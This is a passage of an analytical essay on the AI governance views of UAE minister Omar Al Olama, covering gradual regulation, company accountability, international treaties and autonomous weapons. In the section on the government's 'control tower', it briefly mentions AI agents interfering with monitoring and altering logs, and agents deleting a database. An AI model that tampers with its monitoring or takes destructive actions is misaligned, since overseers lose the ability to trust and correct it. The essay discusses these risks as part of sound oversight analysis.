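Al Olama prefers cooperation mainly because countries the size of the UAE "can't bully large companies", as he said in New Delhi, and are in no position to swing from one extreme to the other to threaten them. He also wants UAE rules to be compatible with those of larger markets such as India and the United States. Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, told the panel that five big technology companies had invested over $200 billion in innovation the year before, twice her country's entire economic output.

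This argument is good for Costa Rica but weaker for the UAE. In the Fortune interview, Al Olama had boasted that the UAE had more computing power per person than any other country, and cited an article in The Economist that said the UAE, the United States and China would determine AI's future. A state with capital to invest, energy for data centres and a large government to sell to can influence companies without threatening them, for example by writing safety conditions into its contracts.

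Gradual restriction also gives companies less certainty than a strict but fixed rule would, unless the government announces in advance what would make it tighten the rules. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on the same panel, wanted regulation to be coherent and predictable so that entrepreneurs could plan.

### The lesson of social media

Al Olama closed his New Delhi answer by returning to social media, a counterexample to the printing press. He said governments had waited so long that now "the only answer is that we restrict". He said they should have constantly assessed the effects, talked to the companies and added restrictions "slowly but continuously" to avoid having to go to extremes.

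This is sensible, but it isn't quite the policy he described for ChatGPT. It imposes small restrictions all along, rather than restricting the technology only if harm appears. The difference matters because governments more or less waited for harm with social media, letting it spread and expecting to deal with problems as they arose. By the time researchers had evidence of harm, which they still dispute, the platforms had billions of users.

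To avoid a repeat, a government would have to decide early what to measure, what result would trigger a restriction and when to review the decision. Al Olama has described an arrangement that at least sets a review date. He told Oxford Business Group that under the Regulations Lab, the UAE tests technologies in a sandbox and decides after six months whether to put them into practice or return to the drawing board. This reverses the order the UAE followed with ChatGPT, because it supervises the technology first and allows freer use later.

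### Harms that leave no time

Gradual restriction works only if a harm starts small, somebody notices it, and a later rule can repair or at least contain it. Bad homework essays and clumsy chatbots meet those conditions, but if an AI system helps someone make a biological weapon, the first clear evidence of harm might be the disaster itself.

The white paper describes the UAE as an advocate of open-source AI, and a state research institute in Abu Dhabi has published its Falcon models for anyone to download. Openness has benefits, including outside scrutiny. But regulators cannot recall a model once people have copied it, so a policy of tightening the rules later would come too late for models already released.

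Al Olama could answer that strict rules in the UAE wouldn't prevent a disaster that began in California or China, and would meanwhile deprive Emiratis of AI's benefits. That argument holds for AI development abroad, but not for the AI that the UAE itself releases or connects to its power stations and hospitals.

For autonomous weapons, Al Olama already makes an exception to his approach of allowing AI first and restricting it if it goes wrong. In October 2026, the Dubai newspaper Emarat Al Youm (2026) reported that he had demanded clear controls to stop autonomous systems from deciding to kill people or launch missiles. The same reasoning would support tests before release for any AI system that could do sudden, irreversible damage, with gradual restriction for everything else. His 2018 round table backed government-sponsored evaluations, so this would not be a big change for him.

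### Holding "labs" to account

In his October 2026 interview with CNBC, Al Olama objected to technology companies calling themselves "labs". According to Al Bayan, he said the word wrongly suggests non-profit institutions that work for the public good and bear no responsibility, when the companies are businesses seeking revenue. He concluded that the debate should be about making them accountable. The point is fair, although the name isn't pure marketing, since OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015.

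He didn't say what accountability would involve. It could place very different burdens on a company, such as paying for damage its agents cause, reporting incidents by a deadline or opening its models to inspectors. It is also hard to see how a state that says it can't bully large companies would impose any of these alone.

He said that the UAE already applies proactive regulations that don't restrict innovation, and that no other country has rules exactly like them. Al Bayan's report doesn't name any of these regulations. The binding rules that come closest to his description cover particular uses or places. A law Dubai passed in 2023 requires operators of autonomous vehicles to have a licence. The same year, the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own laws, began requiring companies to tell people when autonomous systems process their personal data. A 2021 federal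 law against rumours and cybercrime punishes the spread of false information, with or without AI. These rules fit regulation by use quite well, but none of them sets safety standards for frontier models, and the detailed regulations for the federal data protection law have still not been issued. The rules are also not unique to the UAE, since other countries license driverless cars and require notices about automated decisions.

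The cybercrime law also shows how a rule against misinformation can serve a government. Human rights organisations have long criticised it because it lets courts punish people for mocking the state or its institutions. The best-known surveillance accusation came in December 2019, when The New York Times reported that ToTok, a popular messaging app developed in the UAE, was a spying tool for the government. The app's makers denied it. Al Olama's assurance about surveillance earlier that year covered only his own ministry, not the security services.

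The state also has money at stake. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has held shares in OpenAI since 2024. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser and chairs the AI company G42. This concentration of power has drawn hostile coverage, such as Middle East Monitor's *UAE spymaster who wants to ‘eliminate all threats’ seeks an iron grip* (2026). Abu Dhabi's government is also an OpenAI customer. In *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, Essaid (2026) reports a partnership meant to reduce waits from days to minutes, and plans to make AI agents part of the government workforce. The UAE would therefore be judging a company that it partly owns and increasingly depends on. Al Olama has a similar conflict of interest on a smaller scale, because he both promotes and regulates AI.

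Companies also help train the officials who are supposed to understand AI before they regulate it. In late November, *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026) described partnerships to support the government's staff training in agentic AI. Vendors know their products best, but they have little reason to spend time teaching officials when a ministry should refuse to buy them.

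### The control tower

The most concrete safeguard Al Olama has described applies to the government's own AI. In mid-October 2026 he revealed that the federal government has a "control tower" for the AI agents that work in public services, which Sky News Arabia (2026) reported as the system's first disclosure. According to Emarat Al Youm, the system records what the agents do and how they reach decisions, and both AI systems and human staff audit the records continuously. It is meant to supervise the agents' performance and reduce the risk that they stray from their set course. It will have many agents to monitor, because half of federal services are due to move to them.

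Al Olama told Fortune in 2023 that conventional methods can't govern AI and that governments need technology to do it. Using AI to check AI follows from that view. He has a point, since no team of auditors could read every action of thousands of agents. A complete record of those actions would also help a citizen challenge a wrongly refused permit, provided the citizen can obtain it.

The design has to handle agents that interfere with monitoring, as OpenAI's did. A log is only useful if the agent can't alter it, and an AI auditor built on the same model as the agent may miss the same errors. Al Olama's description, as Emarat Al Youm reports it, also leaves out the most important power, the ability to stop an agent before it acts. Reviewing a decision afterwards is good enough for a parking permit, but it is too late when an agent has deleted a database or sent a payment to the wrong account.

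## What kind of international cooperation does he want?

Al Olama wants every country to have a say in how the world governs AI, and he wants the UAE to host the talks. He told TIME in 2023 that he had at first thought the UAE could do a lot on its own, but was now "100% certain" that nobody could govern AI "on an island". He called for a global treaty "that includes everyone".

His change of mind was probably smaller than he made it sound. He hosted foreign experts at the Dubai roundtables of 2018 and 2019, so he was already seeking advice abroad within months of taking office. He may have meant that he once expected the UAE to manage AI's effects at home without help.

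At a forum in May 2023, covered in The National's *UAE AI minister calls for global coalition to police artificial intelligence* (2023), he said that even if the UAE had the best safeguards on Earth, its people would suffer if AI went wrong in China, the United States or Britain. This is a strong argument for cooperation, especially for a small, open country that uses a lot of foreign technology. He also said that countries couldn't wait for business leaders such as OpenAI's Sam Altman to work out a plan with lawmakers.

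### The treaty and the scientific body

Al Olama has not said what the treaty should contain. He told TIME it was healthy for the European Union, China and the United States to regulate AI differently, because nobody would get it right the first time and others could copy whatever worked. A treaty that left room for such experiments could set only minimum rules, which would fit his wish for UAE rules compatible with those of other countries.

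He was clearer about science. He wanted a body "similar to the U.N." where Chinese, American and Emirati scientists would talk to one another and establish what the most advanced AI could do. He called this a "global pulse check" on research and said that it had to be non-political. The idea is a good one because governments that disagree about other things might still accept a shared account of the facts, and would find it hard to negotiate limits without one. But the facts in question are commercial and military secrets, which employers and governments forbid scientists to discuss.

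At the May forum he had asked for a much stronger form of cooperation. He said that if a country starts enriching uranium to weapons grade, "whether they disclose or not, the world knows", and that AI needed "the same level of oversight". This is the closest he has come to describing an international power to monitor AI.

He was too confident about uranium. International inspectors visited Iraq in the 1980s and missed a large secret weapons programme, after which governments gave them wider rights of access. The comparison with AI is still useful because training a frontier model takes so many specialised chips and so much electricity that a country would struggle to hide it completely. But unlike uranium, a finished model can be copied by anyone who obtains the file, so inspectors might learn who was training powerful models without being able to track where the models went.

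The UAE made such a bargain itself in a 2009 agreement with the United States, giving up uranium enrichment in return for American nuclear technology. A similar offer to accept limits or inspections on AI would have strengthened his comparison.

This kind of oversight is also hard to reconcile with his claim that governments can regulate only the uses of AI. Nuclear inspectors monitor a country's enriched uranium before the country uses it. Dubai Future Foundation's *Omar Sultan Al Olama* quotes him telling the CNN journalist Eleni Giokos that the global discussion on AI governance was "a non-starter" and that governments should govern "the use cases" instead. The two positions are compatible if he wants monitoring of the most dangerous systems and separate rules for everything else, but he hasn't said so.

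### The comparison with climate change

In the same conversation, he urged countries to reach a consensus on AI sooner than they had on climate change. The comparison is based on the three reasons he gave Fortune: harm that crosses borders, the consequences of delay and a shortage of experts.

The first point holds for AI's effects, which spread easily, but much less for its causes. Every country emits greenhouse gases, so a climate agreement needs very wide membership to work. But a handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable AI models, so those two governments could do more about frontier AI than the other 190 or so combined. This makes quick action easier, but it weakens the practical case for a treaty that includes every country from the start. Fairness is a better reason to include them all, because people in the other countries will live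 with the results.

His point about delay is sound, but climate change and AI risk get worse in different ways. Warming depends on the total amount of carbon dioxide in the air, which scientists can measure and project decades ahead. AI risk has no agreed measure, and a new model can gain an ability its makers didn't expect, so negotiators couldn't simply set a target and track progress towards it.

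The shortage of experts is real, but it is the weakest part of the comparison, since it applies to almost any new technology.

Climate diplomacy is also a discouraging model. Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, partly because each sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer worked much better. Two dozen countries and the European Community signed it in 1987, it restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined, and eventually every member of the United Nations joined. Because a few companies made most of the chemicals, their production resembles frontier AI more closely than the burning of coal and oil does. The protocol suggests that a treaty can start with a small group of countries and eventually include everyone.

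### The UN, Bletchley Park and Sam Altman

In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, named Al Olama to his new advisory body on AI, as The National (2023) reported. The body's final report, published in September 2024, recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue among governments. The members decided against proposing an agency with powers to inspect and enforce, though they said states might need one if the risks grew. The members produced the report jointly, so it is weak evidence of Al Olama's own view of inspections.

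The UN adopted both recommendations. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes meetings in September 2025 at which the Security Council and the General Assembly discussed the need for more international scrutiny. The scientific panel resembles the body Al Olama asked for two years earlier, and by July 2026 it was warning that AI was advancing faster than scientists could fully understand it. The panel gathers and assesses evidence, but it has no power to make a company or a government reveal what its best system can do, which is the information he wanted rival scientists to share.

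Al Olama also attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), Britain called the summit, the first of its kind, to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. The National's *Bletchley Declaration targets 'harms' in a new age of AI* has a photograph of him there but no remarks. The National reported that the UAE, China and the United States were among the 28 countries that endorsed the summit's declaration. In it, governments accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to work together on the risks, without taking on any binding duties. The endorsement commits the UAE government to that view but doesn't show how likely Al Olama thinks such harm is.

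In February 2024, Al Olama interviewed Altman at the World Governments Summit. Altman said the world would need "some sort of global system" for the most powerful AI, and gave the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model, according to The National's *How do we make sure AI has the human touch?* (2024). The agency sends inspectors to check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. This was Altman's proposal, not Al Olama's. Al Olama had compared AI with uranium nine months earlier, but he was talking about oversight in general and did not propose a particular agency.

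### The UAE as Switzerland

In New Delhi in February 2026, he said that when he took office, nobody was talking about keeping AI advances confidential or forming rival groups of countries, but that powerful language models had changed this. He warned that the world would suffer if countries stopped talking. Governments discussed nuclear weapons in places like Switzerland even at the height of the Cold War, he said, and he thought the UAE could "play that role", according to Digital Watch's transcript.

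In the same answer, he objected to small groups of countries leading the talks. He said only "20 countries or 25 countries" had taken part in the G20's AI meetings and in the Hiroshima process, which Japan started in 2023 when it chaired the G7 group of rich democracies. He wanted to amplify the voices of countries that had no say in those talks, including those in Latin America and the Caribbean.

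The Cold War example doesn't quite support him. An 18-nation committee in Geneva, co-chaired by the United States and the Soviet Union, negotiated much of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The two superpowers wrote the main drafts, and nearly every other country joined the treaty later. So Switzerland hosted the kind of small meeting he complained about. The treaty also let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, which others have resented ever since, and that is a fair reason for him to want more countries involved this time.

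Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, suggested a different way to include small countries, in which like-minded countries first agree within their own regions and then work with other regions. The 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean have some 650 million people between them, she said, enough to get attention. Only four of those countries had an AI strategy when Costa Rica began to write its own. Her approach would take longer than giving small countries a seat at a conference hosted by another country, but it would give them more bargaining power.

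The UAE does have experience as a host. On 13 October 2026, according to Al-Ittihad, it launched an international dialogue with the World Economic Forum to draw up global principles for how strategy is made in the age of agentic AI. That subject is much easier to discuss than limits on frontier models, so success there wouldn't show that the UAE could get the US and China to agree on anything difficult.

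### How neutral is the UAE?

The UAE can't claim to be neutral between the United States and China in AI. On the same New Delhi panel, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan described American policy as getting allies to use American chips and models. He cited the US-UAE AI partnership, formed during President Trump's visit to the UAE in May 2025, as a "template" for others.

The UAE pursued that partnership through years of diplomacy to persuade American officials to sell it the best AI chips, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). During Trump's visit, Emirati leaders unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt data centre complex with OpenAI as its first tenant. G42, the country's leading AI company, had already begun to remove Chinese equipment to keep its access to American technology. Its chief executive said in 2023 that it couldn't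 work with both sides, though Al Olama told TIME that same year that the UAE's job was to "support all the players".

The 2026 war with Iran was a harsher test of the claim. Shortly after the United States and Israel began their strikes, Iran attacked American-owned data centres in the Gulf with drones. Amazon's damaged sites in the UAE and Bahrain were still mostly offline six months later. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington helped make them targets by treating investment in them as a test of loyalty and then using them for military purposes. The magazine belongs to a think tank that opposes American military intervention, so it had a reason to favour that explanation. Whatever Iran's motive was, it did not treat computers in the UAE as neutral property.

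At Dreamforce in September, Al Olama said that because of the attacks, the UAE would change its requirements for data centres and stop promoting where they are, Stan reported. By then the government was revising its plans for the five-gigawatt complex because of the war, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Keeping locations secret is a sensible defence against drones, but it makes international oversight harder, because anyone monitoring the training of frontier models has to know where the large computers are. Governments could give the locations to inspectors in confidence, as they do with some nuclear sites, but they would have to trust the inspectors a great deal in wartime.

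None of this rules the UAE out as a host. Despite its reputation for neutrality, Switzerland quietly agreed in 1951 to limit strategic exports to the Soviet bloc under American pressure. Qatar has an American air base and has still mediated between the United States and the Taliban. The UAE itself has arranged many prisoner exchanges between Russia and Ukraine. A mediator can favour one side as long as both trust it to carry messages honestly and keep secrets. China might accept an invitation to Abu Dhabi on those terms, but it would be less likely to let the UAE check Chinese models or to rely on Emirati judgments about American ones.

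### "Tyrannical" AI

Al Olama took part in the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to all member states, in Geneva on 6 July 2026. The meeting came closer than any earlier one to the inclusive talks he had asked for. The National reported that, to keep AI from becoming tyrannical, he wanted access for "the many ... not just the few", technological infrastructure worldwide and an independent judiciary "to ensure that institutions like the UN can shape the future of AI".

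Wider access would help with one kind of tyranny, in which a few companies or governments hold a tool that everyone else needs. But it wouldn't give users control, because millions of people can use a chatbot while a single company decides what it will do and who may use it. Wider access also gives more people the means to misuse AI, a danger he had stressed for years, and The National's report doesn't cover how he would balance the two. Bogantes Zamora raised another objection at the same event, saying that "access alone is not inclusion" and that 2.2 billion people still had no internet connection. Al Olama had acknowledged in New Delhi that the UAE was one of the "haves", and said that it was helping to build data centres and teach AI skills in Africa and Latin America.

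The judiciary is his most puzzling proposal, because he may have meant either an international court for disputes about AI or independent courts in each country. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE AI Minister Pushes for Guardrails to Keep AI From Becoming 'Tyrannical'* takes him to mean judicial mechanisms that work across borders, but it doesn't quote him saying so. An international court would need states to accept its rulings and a law to apply, but nobody has written the treaty that would provide that law. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have consented, and it couldn't try an AI company. If he meant national courts, the UAE would be an awkward advocate, because a UN expert on judicial independence who visited in 2014 concluded that its executive controlled the courts in practice.

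The state news agency, WAM, gave a very different account of his visit. Al Bayan carried it in Arabic, and Aletihad carried it in English as *On behalf of UAE President, Omar Sultan Al Olama participates* (2026). The Arabic version does not mention tyranny or a judiciary. WAM reports that he asked countries to move from regulating technology to governing its effects, and from focusing on models to building wider systems that connect governments, vital sectors and society. He said that trust in how people use AI would matter as much as having the most advanced model. He also promoted the UAE's plans for agentic AI in government, met Guterres and promised support for the UN's work.

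Both accounts may be accurate, since he could have made both points in the same speech. The state agency's version fits his long-held preference for regulating uses. It is also less demanding for the UAE, because a call to govern effects doesn't commit a government to anything specific, whereas an independent court could rule against one. Without a full transcript, it is hard to know how much he emphasized the judiciary, and WAM's omission of it is a reason to doubt that the idea is settled UAE policy.

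### Weapons

On 14 October 2026 Al Olama called on the major powers to reach a consensus on regulating AI in destructive systems, and said the world needed a united strategy on AI in weapons (Christou, 2026, *'Minimise catastrophes': UAE's AI minister highlights dangers of autonomous arms*). He had already asked for a treaty on autonomous weapons in 2019, so this is one of his most consistent positions. His emphasis was different in *UAE minister lays out pressing need and challenges of integrating AI*, an earlier article in The National about AI in defence, where he said the main challenge was local expertise and worried about people deploying systems they don't understand. Training can help with that problem, but it won't stop a well-trained army from deliberately handing decisions to a machine.

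On weapons, he turned to the major powers first, although he had objected in New Delhi to talks among a limited set of countries. Starting with the major powers makes sense here because a ban would do little if the largest arms producers stayed out, even if every small country signed it.

Those producers are the main obstacle. A UN group of government experts has been working on lethal autonomous weapons by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Support has grown for a two-tier structure, according to *Artificial intelligence and international security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. States would ban weapons that can't comply with the laws of war and restrict all others, but they still disagree about which weapons belong in each tier.

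A week after Al Olama spoke, the UN announced a separate initiative on military AI (ABC News, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, 2026). At UN talks on AI weapons in November, countries agreed to hold more talks but made no firm commitment to rein in the weapons (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The talks left open whether any future rules would be legally binding.

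The UAE's closest partner in AI therefore helped weaken the kind of agreement Al Olama wanted. The UAE could use its good access in Washington to press for binding rules. It also has an interest to declare, because EDGE, a state-owned arms group in Abu Dhabi, makes attack drones.

### Members, powers and enforcement

Al Olama has been fairly clear about who should take part in international cooperation on AI, but much less clear about what they should be able to do.

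| Proposal | Members | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| Global coalition (May 2023) | Countries around the world | Oversight as rigorous as for uranium |
| Treaty (2023) | Everyone | Not specified |
| Scientific body (2023) | Scientists from rival states, including China and the United States | Find out what the most advanced AI can do |
| UAE as host (February 2026) | All regions | Discuss what is acceptable |
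| Independent judiciary (July 2026) | Not specified | Help bodies such as the UN to shape AI |
| Agreement on weapons (October 2026) | Major powers first | Stop machines from deciding to kill |

He has not explained how anyone would enforce these. Rival powers are most likely to disagree about enforcement. They would have to decide who may enter a data centre, what counts as a violation, and what happens to a country that refuses inspection. Still, a minister from a country of the UAE's size can reasonably leave the drafting to negotiators, and a detailed plan might put off the governments he hopes to host.

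The UAE could run a trial at home by inviting scientists from several countries, including China, to check what its largest data centres are training, under rules that protect commercial secrets and keep the centres' locations private. The United States would probably have to agree, since the chips are American, and its reply would show how free the UAE is to act as a neutral host.
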